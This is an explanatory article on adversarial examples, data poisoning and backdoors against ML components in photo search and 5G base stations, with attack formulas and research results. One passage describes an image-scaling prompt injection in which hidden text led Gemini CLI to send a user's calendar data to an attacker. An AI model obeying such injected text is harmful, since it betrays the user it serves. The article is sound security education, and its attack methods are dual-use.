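# Data poisoning and adversarial inputs against AI components inside larger software systems

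## How does an AI model work inside larger software, and where can an attacker reach it?

Data poisoning and adversarial inputs are two ways of deliberately making a machine-learning model err. An adversarial input is an input, such as a photograph or a radio measurement, that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers usually call it an "adversarial example" and the attack "evasion". Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker adds or changes some of the data from which the model learns, so that the trained model has a fault the attacker chose. The standard classification of such attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that writes signatures for computer worms, and 2008, against spam filters.

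In a product, a model is almost always one part among many, as the textbook chapter *From Models to Systems* points out, but most teaching and research look at the model by itself. Security research has a similar focus. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (Chen and Babar, 2022) sorted 52 papers on threats to such software and found 30 about models, 15 about data and 7 about the system as a whole. So there is much more evidence on how to fool a model than on what happens to the program around it.

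### A learned component among ordinary code

A component is a trained model that does one job inside a larger program. The pipeline is the chain of steps, some learned and some hand-written, that leads from raw input to what the program finally does. Developers can often replace one component without changing the rest. For example, PhotoPrism's *Face Recognition* documents a photo program in which the model that finds faces and the model that describes them have separate settings.

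Ordinary code follows rules written by a programmer. A sorting function, for example, has an exact specification, and a tester can check the output against it. Nobody can specify exactly which arrangements of pixels are a picture of a particular woman, so developers collect examples and fit a function to them. The result only approximates the boundary they intended, and they can't fix the resulting errors by repairing a faulty line of code. The chapter *Security and Privacy*, from the same textbook, traces adversarial inputs to these errors, which occur wherever the learned boundary differs from the intended one and which attackers look for.

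A model usually passes only numbers to the rest of the program, where hand-written code acts on them. *FaceNet* (2015), an influential early face recognition system, turns each picture of a face into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that pictures of the same person lie close together. The program then computes the distance d between the embeddings of two pictures and applies a rule such as "same person if d < 1.1". Distances run from 0, for identical faces, to 4. In one set of examples, pictures of the same person in different light and poses were 0.78, 0.99 and 1.04 apart, and pictures of different people were between 1.22 and 1.33 apart, so a threshold of 1.1 sorts every pair correctly.

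The margins are thin, though. Someone who can alter one photo in the 1.04 pair has to raise the distance by less than a tenth to make the code treat one person as two, and the code would still be working as written.

### From a photo to a search result

Ente's *Machine Learning* is an unusually full public description of a photo pipeline. Ente's photo service is encrypted and the company cannot see its customers' pictures, so it runs its models on their phones or computers.

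The app decrypts and decodes an image and prepares it with code that Ente wrote separately for each platform. A detection model called YOLO5Face proposes regions that may contain a face, and a filter discards duplicates. If the model finds no face, the face pipeline stops for that photo. Otherwise, geometric code moves each face into a standard position so that tilt and size have less effect on the next model, MobileFaceNet, which produces the embedding. The app also records how blurred each face is. Once the app has processed the library, a clustering algorithm groups the embeddings, ideally with one group per person. After the user names a group, searching for that name brings up its photos.

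For free-text searches such as "dinner party with parents", the app instead uses one model to embed the photos and a companion model to embed the query. It then shows every photo whose embedding is similar enough to the query's.

On the face route, only the detection and embedding steps are learned. An attacker who wants to disappear from search results can target either one. Fooling the detector is enough, because the later steps then receive no face to process.

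The larger services follow the same outline but also use cues other than the face. Google's *Set up and manage your face groups*, a help page for Google Photos, describes finding faces, turning them into numerical "face models", and grouping the similar ones. Google may also group photos that were taken close together in time and show matching clothing. Apple says its Photos app in iOS 15 also uses an embedding of the upper body, which the app compares only among pictures from the same occasion, when people are presumably wearing the same clothes. These cues could put a photo in the right group even if someone has altered the face in it to prevent a match.

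### From a radio measurement to a 5G transmission

A mobile base station divides a limited band of radio spectrum among the phones around it, and it revises the division every fraction of a millisecond. To do this well, it needs to know how good each phone's link is. *A closed-loop 2×4 downlink MIMO Framework for 5G New Radio using OpenAirInterface* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The station broadcasts a reference signal that the phone already knows. The phone compares the signal it receives with the original, estimates the state of the radio channel, and reports it back. These reports, called channel state information, cover the quality of the link, the number of parallel data streams it can carry, and how the station's antennas should shape the signal. The station doesn't have to follow them, but the implementation in that paper follows all three.

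A learned model can then propose how to divide the spectrum among users. *RRM-GPT* (Aboulfotouh, Bin Sediq and colleagues, 2026) presents one built at the University of Calgary and the equipment maker Ericsson. It produces an allocation piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence word by word. In the paper's worked example, the model picks User 7, who has a lot of data waiting. It chooses transmission rate setting 18 based on the channel quality that User 7's phone reported. At that rate, the waiting data needs twelve blocks of spectrum, and the model places them from block 24 onwards. The station sends the phone a short control message with these details and transmits accordingly. The channel report also determines how much room the control message gets, so a false report distorts the whole series of choices.

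The model learned from logs of past decisions, which doesn't guarantee that its choices will be valid. Before the model chooses, ordinary code therefore removes any value that would violate the standard or conflict with an earlier allocation. This prevents impossible allocations, but it doesn't stop a valid allocation based on falsified information.

Such models now run in commercial networks. Ericsson (2026) trained one on real network data and tested it with the operator SoftBank in Japan, where it predicted channel capacity and chose the downlink rate in real time. Data speeds and spectrum efficiency both rose by about 10 percent on average. In another release, Ericsson (2026) announced large-scale trials on T-Mobile's live 5G traffic.

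The 5G model counts as perception even though it uses no camera. It infers physical conditions from an imperfect measurement of the surroundings, and the station acts on the inference. The big difference from the photo service is who holds the sensor. In 5G, the sensor is often the phone of a customer whom the operator has no particular reason to trust.

### Where an attacker can act

An attacker can reach an AI model from outside the software by changing the physical surroundings that its sensors measure. For example, a person can wear something that changes how their face appears in photographs anyone takes. Similarly, a transmitter can disturb a radio signal so that a working phone reports a wrong measurement. *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks* (2025) lists signal-level evasion among the threats to mobile networks. These physical attacks are harder than editing a file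 because the change has to work despite distance, angle and noise. *FRAME* (2025), a method for rating such risks, therefore has separate questions for altering inputs digitally and for placing an object in front of a sensor.

An attacker who has access to the image file can choose every pixel before uploading it. In 5G, an attacker can similarly control the measurements a phone reports. *From Telemetry to Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the data in open mobile networks, describes botnets of compromised phones that send false measurements.

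The software then preprocesses the input. Cropping, shrinking and aligning may remove a small perturbation (the change an attacker makes to an input), but an attacker who knows the exact procedure can allow for it. For instance, PhotoPrism's detector works on a 720-pixel thumbnail, so detail that exists only at full size never reaches it. Ente's engineers wrote their own resizing routines because artefacts from careless resizing can badly affect a model's output. An attacker may be able to cause such artefacts deliberately.

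The program also stores data to compare new inputs against, which in a photo service means embeddings and face groups. In its first round of clustering, Apple's app represents each group by a running average of its embeddings, so a wrongly added face shifts the average that the app uses to judge later faces. Apple filters out unclear faces partly because bad detections tended to build up in the gallery of known people.

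Mobile networks have shared stores too, above all in O-RAN, an open design in which software from different suppliers controls the radio equipment. Third-party programs called xApps run on an O-RAN controller, adjust the network in near real time, and read measurements from a common data layer. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (2025) considers a malicious xApp that has permission to write to this layer, perhaps because the access rules are too loose. It can feed false measurements to other xApps without touching their models. The paper calls this data poisoning, but by NIST's definitions it is evasion, since no model is trained on the false data. Papers on 5G often confuse the two terms.

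Poisoning, in the strict sense, targets training data. According to *Security and Privacy*, attackers can reach this data through public datasets, crowdsourced collection and labelling, and usage records that are later used for training. *ML-Enabled Open RAN* (2026) gives an example from mobile networks, where participants exaggerate the interference they suffer, which biases the trained model for as long as it is in service.

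Many developers don't train their own models, so an attacker can reach their software through the model's supplier. Ente depends in part on public data and on models that others have trained. O-RAN operators can buy xApps with models inside, and *ML-Enabled Open RAN* warns of backdoors in them, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. The industry body O-RAN ALLIANCE (2026) requires suppliers to sign their applications and lists data poisoning prevention among its mandatory security requirements. A signature shows who shipped the program and that nobody has changed it since, but it gives no evidence about what the model inside has learned.

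Finally, an attacker can reach a model through feedback. Google Photos asks users whether two groups show the same person, and they can answer "Same", "Different" or "Not sure". These answers correct the groups directly, and if a company also retrains on them, they become training data that any user can write. In 5G, users don't have to submit feedback, because operators and vendors record scheduling decisions all the time, and a model like RRM-GPT learns from those logs. A false channel report can therefore mislead the current model and end up in the next one's training set. Ente has mostly closed this route because it has no access to user data, but this makes it more dependent on other people's models.

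### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Which of these points matter depends on the attacker. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and a claim that an attack "works" means little without one. *SoK* (2026), a paper on attackers who collude, builds its threat models from objectives, capabilities, knowledge, and access to the model and its training data. It also distinguishes eight roles around a model, including suppliers of data, code or a pre-trained model, the people who train the model, the service's operators, and its clients. Anyone in these roles could be the attacker, or one of several.

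*Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Power Allocation* (Manoj, Sadeghi and Larsson, 2021) gives an example from mobile networks. The target is a model that divides a station's transmitting power among phones using their reported positions, not channel reports. The attacker wants the model to allocate more power than the station has, and can shift the positions that reach the model by distances on the order of centimetres, for instance by spoofing satellite navigation signals. In the main experiments, the attacker knows the model completely.

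That last assumption is called white-box access, which Vassilev and colleagues define as full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the model's design. Researchers make this very strong assumption mainly to learn how bad the worst case is. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to send inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing a model's architecture but not its parameters, the numbers set during training.

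Researchers define a "black-box" attacker differently. *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026) uses the term for one who can reach only the model and its output, while Manoj and colleagues use it for one with no access to the trained model or limited knowledge of it. Two success rates for "black-box" attacks may therefore involve quite different attackers.

The pipelines also differ in how much an attacker can learn about the model. Ente names its face models publicly and runs them on customers' devices, so an attacker starts with at least grey-box knowledge and may get close to white-box. The owner of an ordinary phone on a 5G network sees only what the phone reported and what the base station granted in return.

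### The NIST classification

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on predictive models, which classify or estimate, by stage and by the attacker's goal and knowledge. The stages are training, when the model learns, and use (their term is deployment), when the finished model handles new inputs. The goals are to break availability (other people can no longer rely on the service), integrity (the model produces what the attacker wants) or privacy (the attacker extracts information about the model or its training data). They also list six attacker capabilities, which map fairly well onto the points of attack above: control over training data, the model, inputs in use, source code and labels, plus the ability to query the model. The entries below are illustrations of the categories, not records of actual attacks.

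| NIST category | Photo service | 5G base station |
|---|---|---|
| Stage: training time | Mislabelled faces in a public dataset that the model's supplier uses | False measurements in the logs used for training |
| Stage: use time | An altered photo that gets the wrong embedding | A false channel report from a phone |
| Goal: availability | Face groups so muddled that search is useless | Allocations so poor that other phones lose service |
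| Goal: integrity | One person's photos filed under another's name | Extra capacity for the attacker's phone |
| Goal: privacy | Finding out whose faces were in the training data | Inferring facts about the traffic in the training logs |
| Knowledge: white-box | Has the model and knows how its supplier trained it | Has the operator's model and its training data |
| Knowledge: grey-box | Knows which published model the service started from | Knows the architecture but not the parameters |
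| Knowledge: black-box | Uploads photos and looks at the groups | Sends reports and looks at the allocations |

Some attacks don't clearly belong to one stage. A backdoor usually needs poisoned data during training and then an input containing the trigger during use. Vassilev and colleagues call it the only attack in the literature that requires control over both. Corrupting a stored face group is harder to classify because it happens during use and doesn't change the model's parameters but, like poisoning, continues to affect photos that the attacker never touched.

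## How can an altered input make a perception model wrong?

Attackers usually find an adversarial input by taking an ordinary input, setting a limit on how much it may change, and searching within that limit for the change that makes the model most wrong. With white-box access, the search is a short calculation. Attackers who have less access, or who can only put an object in front of a camera, need other methods.

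### The attack as an optimisation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's problem like this:

max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Here x is the original input, such as the pixel values of a photo, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the model's parameters. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. Developers train the model to make L small, while the attacker adds a perturbation δ to x to make L large. The attacker must choose δ from a set S, which most commonly lets every pixel change by at most a small amount ε. This limit is a rough way to require that a person wouldn't notice the change.

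Under the formula, any wrong answer counts as a success. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker replaces y with that answer and minimizes the loss instead of maximizing it.

The simplest way to solve the problem approximately is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

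The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel, how fast the loss would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, giving +1 where brightening the pixel raises the loss and −1 where darkening it does. Multiplying by ε sets each pixel's change to the full amount allowed. The attack takes little effort because the software that trains neural networks already computes gradients. It changes the picture and keeps the parameters fixed, the reverse of training.

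### Why small changes add up

A linear model shows why this can work even when ε is tiny. Suppose the model multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. The picture has 10,000 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the weights are a mix of 0.01 and −0.01. The original picture scores 0.6, so the model answers "yes".

The attacker darkens each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Together, the 10,000 changes lower the score by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, and the answer becomes "no". This assumes that no pixel is already at its minimum or maximum brightness. In an ordinary image file, which stores 256 brightness levels, a change of 0.01 is only two or three levels.

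Random noise of the same size would have almost no effect. If each pixel went up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.01, a hundred times less than under the attack. This is why a model can work well on noisy photos and still fail against an attacker.

In general, the score can move by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. With more pixels, an attacker can move the score further without changing any one pixel by more.

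Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on several models. A simple linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 percent on normal images and 99 percent on images altered with ε = 0.25. A change of that size is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits. In one example, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep network that classifies photos.

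They concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described this as the generally accepted explanation at the time, but later evidence counts against it. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered version did not share a region in which the network is exactly linear, and that the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The arithmetic above is therefore right for linear models, but at best a partial explanation for deep ones.

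Vassilev and colleagues mention a rival explanation, which is that models rely on "non-robust features". These are patterns that help predict the label but don't match anything people perceive, so an attacker can change them without changing what a person sees.

### From one step to many

In a deep network, the best direction changes as the picture changes, so a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps instead:

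xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Each round computes the gradient at the current picture xₜ and moves every pixel by a small step α. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. The attack often starts from a random point within this limit, and it can restart from other random points in case one search gets stuck.

Mądry and colleagues attacked a model of handwritten digits using 40 gradient steps of size 0.01, with the total perturbation limited to 0.3. To test how much the starting point mattered, they ran the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different perturbations with very similar losses. The researchers took this as evidence that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they couldn't rule out rare perturbations that are much worse for the model.

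The extra steps make the attack stronger. One of their networks, trained to resist attack, classified 87.3 percent of unaltered small colour photos correctly. The one-step method cut this to 56.1 percent, and 20 steps of projected gradient descent cut it to 45.8 percent. A developer who tested only with the one-step method would overestimate how robust the model is.

### Moving a face embedding

A face matcher usually has no list of labels to get wrong. It compares a photo's embedding with the one stored at enrolment, the step at which the service saves a person's reference face. The attacker therefore works on the distance D between embeddings instead of the loss. If f is the embedding model, there are two possible goals:

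Evasion: max over δ in S of D(f(x + δ), e_owner)

Impersonation: min over δ in S of D(f(x + δ), e_target)

In evasion, also called dodging, the attacker pushes the embedding away from the stored one, e_owner, until the program no longer recognises the person. In impersonation, the attacker pulls it towards someone else's, e_target. The same gradient methods work for both. Many systems measure similarity by the angle between embeddings. Against these, the attacker lowers the similarity to e_owner for evasion or raises the similarity to e_target for impersonation.

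Evasion should be easier than impersonation, because an evader can move the face's embedding in any direction away from the owner's, while an impersonator has to move it close to one particular point. In the earlier FaceNet examples, an evader starting from the least similar matching pair would have to increase the distance by only 0.06 to reach the threshold, while an impersonator would have to reduce it by at least 0.12.

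### Attacking through repeated queries

An attacker without the model's parameters can't compute a gradient directly but may be able to estimate one. Vassilev and colleagues divide these attacks by what the service returns. In a score-based attack, the service returns a number, such as a confidence or a similarity. The attacker changes the input slightly, queries the service again, and uses the difference in the score to choose the next change. In a decision-based attack, the service returns only its final answer. One such method starts from an input that already gets the wrong answer and moves it towards the original picture in small random steps, rejecting any step that brings back the right answer.

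Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The number depends heavily on how many values the attacker has to choose. Cao, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, attacked an anti-spoofing model, the part of a face check that should reject printed photos and screens. Their attack tints the whole picture, so the attacker chooses only three values, the strengths of red, green and blue. It succeeded on every image, needed 34 queries on average and used only the model's final answers. General-purpose methods that also succeeded on every image averaged between 189 and 1,589 queries. The tint is obvious to anyone watching, but nobody is watching at an unattended door.

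In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) used similarity scores to design a forehead patch. The search starts with a blank patch, tries a batch of random grey blobs, keeps the one that most reduces the wearer's similarity to their own reference photo, and repeats. This took about 10,000 queries to ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model.

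They ran these queries on their own copy of the model. The paper lists some of the limits that cloud services place on how fast a customer can send requests. At 20 requests a minute, the limit on Microsoft's free tier, 10,000 queries would take more than eight hours. At the default paid rate of ten a second, they would take about 17 minutes. Such limits slow the attack but don't prevent it.

### Attacks that transfer

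A transfer attack can work without any queries to the target model. The attacker builds the adversarial input using a substitute model's gradients, then presents it to the target. The success of these attacks varies widely. Mądry and colleagues tested seven-step attacks from different sources on the resistant photo network described above. Its accuracy fell to 50.0 percent when they built the attack on the network itself, 64.2 percent when they used a separately trained copy, and 86.0 percent when they used a copy that had not been trained against attacks. Its normal accuracy was 87.3 percent.

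Many experiments overstate how well attacks work by giving the substitute model the same training data and design as the target. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) began *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* after trying to test large companies' models and realising that they didn't know what substitute to train. They collected pictures from both Google and Bing for three two-way tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. They then trained 72 models that differed in data source, design and class balance, and attacked each model with inputs built on the others.

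When the substitute and the target had different designs, most attacks barely worked. The best was one designed specifically for transfer. Simple edits that use no model, such as blurring the picture or covering part of it with a black square, did better than the gradient-based and other optimised attacks in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly where the designs differed. The attacks were allowed to change the pictures quite visibly, so subtler ones would probably transfer even less well.

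This makes published models, such as those in Ente's photo search, attractive targets, because an attacker can build the attack on the same design.

Researchers don't agree on why transfer works. *RobustBlack* (2024) lists a series of proposed explanations, some with conflicting evidence. Most share the idea that models trained for similar tasks develop similar weaknesses. For example, if two models rely on the same non-robust feature, changing it will mislead both.

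*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) explains adversarial attacks by how networks store features. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap, and an attack on one can disturb another. The paper proves that if two models' feature arrangements differ only by a rotation, the best attack is the same for both. In its experiments, 98 percent of attacks transferred between the models with the most similar arrangements, 33 percent between those with partly similar ones, and 5 percent between those with the least similar.

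*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that an attack made for one detector was more likely to fool another if the two had the same underlying network or the same pretraining, the general training a model gets before it learns a specific task. Which factor mattered more depended on the attack. Many companies adapt the same few public models, so their products may share weaknesses even if their own training data differ.

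Training a model to resist attacks can also make it a better substitute for attackers to use when developing attacks on other models. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), models trained this way rely more on features that many other models also use, so attacks developed against them transfer more widely. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that attacks transferred more easily between resistant models than between ordinary ones, even when the designs differed.

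### The 2025 face recognition attack challenge

*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues) describes a competition at a biometrics conference that tested transfer attacks against face systems that their builders had tried to protect. The organisers built the attacks on a public ArcFace model, without access to the contestants' systems. They gave the teams clean face photos and altered ones covering ten kinds of attack. The final test used a private set of good-quality photos similar to those in visa applications, with 44,000 evasion attacks and 220,000 impersonation attacks.

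The private test used four methods. Two were variants of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). PI-FGSM concentrates the changes in small patches, and SI-FGSM combines gradients from several scaled versions of the image to improve transfer to other models. The other two methods used no gradients. One drew a grid of black lines over the face, and the other altered the most significant bits of the pixel values, which leaves visible damage. PI-FGSM was also in the training data, so only three methods were new to the teams.

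In one competition track, teams had to detect altered photos. The winning detector missed 0.19 percent of them and wrongly flagged 3.5 percent of clean ones. All the detectors had the most trouble with grids of black lines.

In the other track, the systems had to keep recognising people correctly. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against three of the four entries. The fourth entry was nearly identical to Gradient Ascent's.

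| Attack | Goal | Team-Roma (winner) | Gradient Ascent | SaeidUCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black grid | Evasion | 71.09 | 73.15 | 53.83 |
| Most significant bits | Evasion | 81.75 | 99.95 | 94.98 |
| PI-FGSM | Evasion | 40.63 | 27.57 | 41.15 |
| SI-FGSM | Evasion | 14.00 | 20.81 | 41.30 |
| PI-FGSM | Impersonation | 19.84 | 13.87 | 46.82 |
| SI-FGSM | Impersonation | 6.10 | 10.86 | 47.08 |

The crude attacks, such as adding thick black lines, did the most damage. Team-Roma blurred each photo slightly before matching it, which removes much of the fine detail that gradient attacks add but leaves thick black lines mostly intact.

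Against the better systems, the same method succeeded about twice as often at evasion as at impersonation. Tremoço and colleagues conclude that evasion is generally easier and say this held for all teams, but SaeidUCC's results went the other way. That team's system had an error rate of 39 percent even on clean photos, so its results are weak evidence.

The low figures for gradient attacks offer only limited reassurance, because the organisers made the attacks without knowing the defences. In an adaptive attack, someone who knew that Team-Roma's system blurred its inputs could include the blurring in the search for a perturbation that survives it.

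### Attacks with physical objects

A physical attack has to survive changes of angle, distance, light and camera. The standard way to achieve this is to build the variation into the search:

max over δ in S of the average, over transformations t, of L(θ, t(x + δ), y)

Each t is a random combination of changes, such as a rotation, a different brightness or some blur. The attacker looks for a perturbation that works well on average across these combinations, a method called expectation over transformation. For an object such as a pair of glasses, S limits the changes to one part of the picture and to colours a printer can produce, but the changes may be large.

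When Cao and colleagues added random rotations of up to 60 degrees and variations in light, all the general-purpose query attacks they compared failed completely. Their own tint attack still worked, but the average number of queries it needed rose from 76 to 24,315.

Sharif and colleagues showed in 2016 that a person could print such an attack and wear it as patterned eyeglass frames. The frames could hide the wearer from a face recognition system or make it mistake them for someone else. Vassilev and colleagues describe them as one of the first physical attacks. Researchers have since tried many other objects, including stickers, face masks and projected light, which the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) covers. Clothing can also fool the models that find people or objects in a picture. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) mentions a patterned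 T-shirt that succeeded 57 percent of the time against the detector YOLOv2.

The forehead patch by Kaznacheev and colleagues is a direct successor to the glasses. Ten people wore a printed copy while walking towards a camera, indoors and outdoors. ArcFace, the model used to design the patch, misidentified them in 63 to 72 percent of video frames. FaceNet, which was not used to design it, misidentified them in 92 to 99 percent.

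The patch worked better on FaceNet, the model it wasn't designed for, perhaps because any change to the forehead easily confuses FaceNet. In digital tests on one dataset, a patch of skin copied from another person's forehead fooled FaceNet 68 percent of the time and ArcFace only 6 percent. The optimised patch reached 86 percent on FaceNet, so much of the apparent transfer may come from FaceNet's own weakness. The trial with real wearers had no comparison with a plain patch. The patch is also conspicuous, a limitation noted in the paper.

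In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) did include such a comparison. They looked for patterns of stripes or chevrons that anyone could paint on their face in five to ten minutes, with the aim that a single pattern would work on every face. The search adjusted only the colours, width and angle. They first tested the best patterns on pictures, using an image generator to add the paint realistically, and then painted 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photos.

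The best pattern cut the average accuracy of ten face recognition models to 26 percent on the generated pictures. On real faces, the same pattern cut it only from 99.5 to 80.2 percent, and a random pattern cut it to 94.9 percent. One large network was right on 12 percent of the generated pictures and 95 percent of the real ones. Older FaceNet models did much worse on real faces, with accuracies of 49 and 55 percent.

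The paint lowered the models' similarity scores for photos of the same person, but often not by enough to prevent a match. The photos were sharp and evenly lit, so the scores without paint were well above the match threshold. A stricter threshold would make it easier for the paint to prevent a match, and several volunteers said they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing it. The paint might therefore work better against a search through millions of faces, where a system needs a strict threshold to avoid false matches, but the study didn't test that.

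Three-dimensional objects may be more effective. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), another survey, reports that textured 3D masks had success rates above 90 percent against commercial face recognition. Unlike face paint, these masks need a 3D printer and a careful fit.

### Attacks on image resizing

An image-scaling attack exploits the ordinary code that shrinks a picture before it reaches the model. The simplest way to shrink a picture is to keep some pixels and discard the rest. To shrink a 1024×1024 picture to 256×256, the program keeps one pixel from each 4×4 block, and the model receives only those pixels. An attacker who knows which pixels are kept can replace them with those of a completely different picture and leave the other 15 in every block unchanged. A person viewing the full-size image still sees mostly the original.

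The attacker needs to know how the program resizes images but doesn't need to know anything about the model. The model may work perfectly, since it correctly describes the resized picture it receives.

Most software uses smoother methods that combine several pixels into one, but these can be vulnerable too. Bicubic resizing, for example, calculates each new pixel from 16 old ones and gives some of them much more weight than others. An attacker can concentrate the changes on the pixels with the most weight.

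Researchers first used image-scaling attacks against older vision systems that required a fixed image size. In August 2025, *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, showed that these attacks also work against modern AI assistants. The firm hid text in the dark areas of a picture. When the software shrank the picture, the background turned red and the black letters became readable. The assistant then followed the text as if it were an instruction from the user, which is known as prompt injection.

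In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The hidden text made the assistant send data from the user's calendar to the attacker's email address. This also depended on a setting that let the assistant use a connected service, Zapier, without asking for confirmation. The attack worked on several other products, including Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI service Genspark. The researchers first had to work out how each product resized images by sending test patterns such as checkerboards and looking at the distortions. They didn't report success rates.

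*Chameleon* (2025) used the model's responses to gradually improve text hidden in a picture. It succeeded 84.5 percent of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 32.1 percent for fixed pictures. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) generated pictures whose text became readable only after heavy shrinking. In 300 test cases, these pictures worked 58.75 percent of the time on average against four commercial models.

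Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads rather than shrink images and rely on finding a safer resizing method. If shrinking is unavoidable, it recommends showing users the picture the model will receive. A preview helps when someone gives an assistant a single picture, but it would hardly help a photo service that processes a whole library in the background.

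## How does poisoned training data change a model?

In data poisoning, the victim damages their own model by training it on data an attacker has corrupted. The model may then perform badly on everything, give a wrong output for one input the attacker chose, or contain a backdoor.

### One optimisation inside another

Training is a search for the parameters θ with the lowest total loss over the training examples, as Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg set out in *BadNets* (2017). If D is the clean data and P is the poison, the victim ends up with:

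θ*(P) = the θ that minimises the sum of L(θ, x, y) over all examples (x, y) in D and P

The attacker's problem has this one inside it:

min over P of A(θ*(P))

A is the attacker's own loss, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants. The attacker usually also has to keep P small.

Calculating which poisoned data will have the intended effect is much harder than finding an adversarial input for a finished model. A change to one poisoned picture affects the model only through the whole training run, so the attacker would have to calculate how the change alters the result of that run. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the exact problem as intractable for deep networks and solves an approximation. In most other attacks, the attacker builds the poison by a rule of thumb instead, and researchers then train a model to see whether it worked.

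The attacker's goal determines A:

General loss of accuracy: A = −(average of L(θ*, x, y) over ordinary inputs)

Error on one chosen input t: A = L(θ*, t, y_bad)

Backdoor: A = average of L(θ*, x + trigger, y_bad) over ordinary inputs

Here y_bad is the wrong answer the attacker wants. NIST classes a general loss of accuracy as an attack on availability and the other two as attacks on integrity. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, cite an earlier result in which changing 3 percent of the training set cut test accuracy by 11 percent, even with strong defences, though a victim can easily notice such a drop.

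An attacker who plants a targeted error or a backdoor wants the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs to stay high. Shafahi and colleagues give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer can't edit that email to make it an adversarial input, but may be able to influence what the filter learns. An attacker can reuse a backdoor on different inputs, but only if they can put the trigger into each one.

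### Backdoors with changed labels

Gu and colleagues first built a backdoor into a model that reads handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, added a small bright mark to the bottom right corner of each copy, and labelled it as the next digit up, so a marked 3 was labelled 4. Then they trained a standard network on the originals and the copies. That corner is always dark in normal images, so only the mark distinguished the mislabelled copies from the originals, and the network reached a low loss by learning that the mark changes the answer.

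The poisoned model misread 0.48 percent of unmarked digits, compared with 0.50 percent for a model trained on clean data. It misread more than 99 percent of marked digits in the way the attackers intended. Some of the filters in its first layer responded specifically to the mark.

The same method worked on a traffic sign detector trained on 8,612 US images. The triggers were pictures about the size of a Post-it note, placed on the sign, and the poisoned copies of stop signs were labeled "speed limit". The table gives percentages for the clean model and three backdoored ones.

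| Test | Honest model | Yellow square | Bomb picture | Flower picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs read correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed limit signs read correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs read correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average on clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Stop signs with the trigger read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

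The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and the model called it a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence. (They made sure no cars were around and took the note down afterwards.)

These attackers could do more than poison the training data. Gu and colleagues assumed that the victim had outsourced all of the training, and for some of the digit attacks they changed training settings so that the model would learn the backdoor.

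In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed a much weaker attacker, who could add a few labelled pictures but knew nothing about the model or the rest of its training data. The target was a face recognition model that identified 1,283 people in pictures, using a dataset of about 600,000 video frames.

In one simple attack, researchers took one photo of one person, made five copies with slight random noise, and labelled them as somebody else. After training on data that included these copies, the model identified the original photo and new noisy copies of it as the other person in all ten trials. This result is weaker than it sounds because the test pictures were nearly identical to the poisoned copies.

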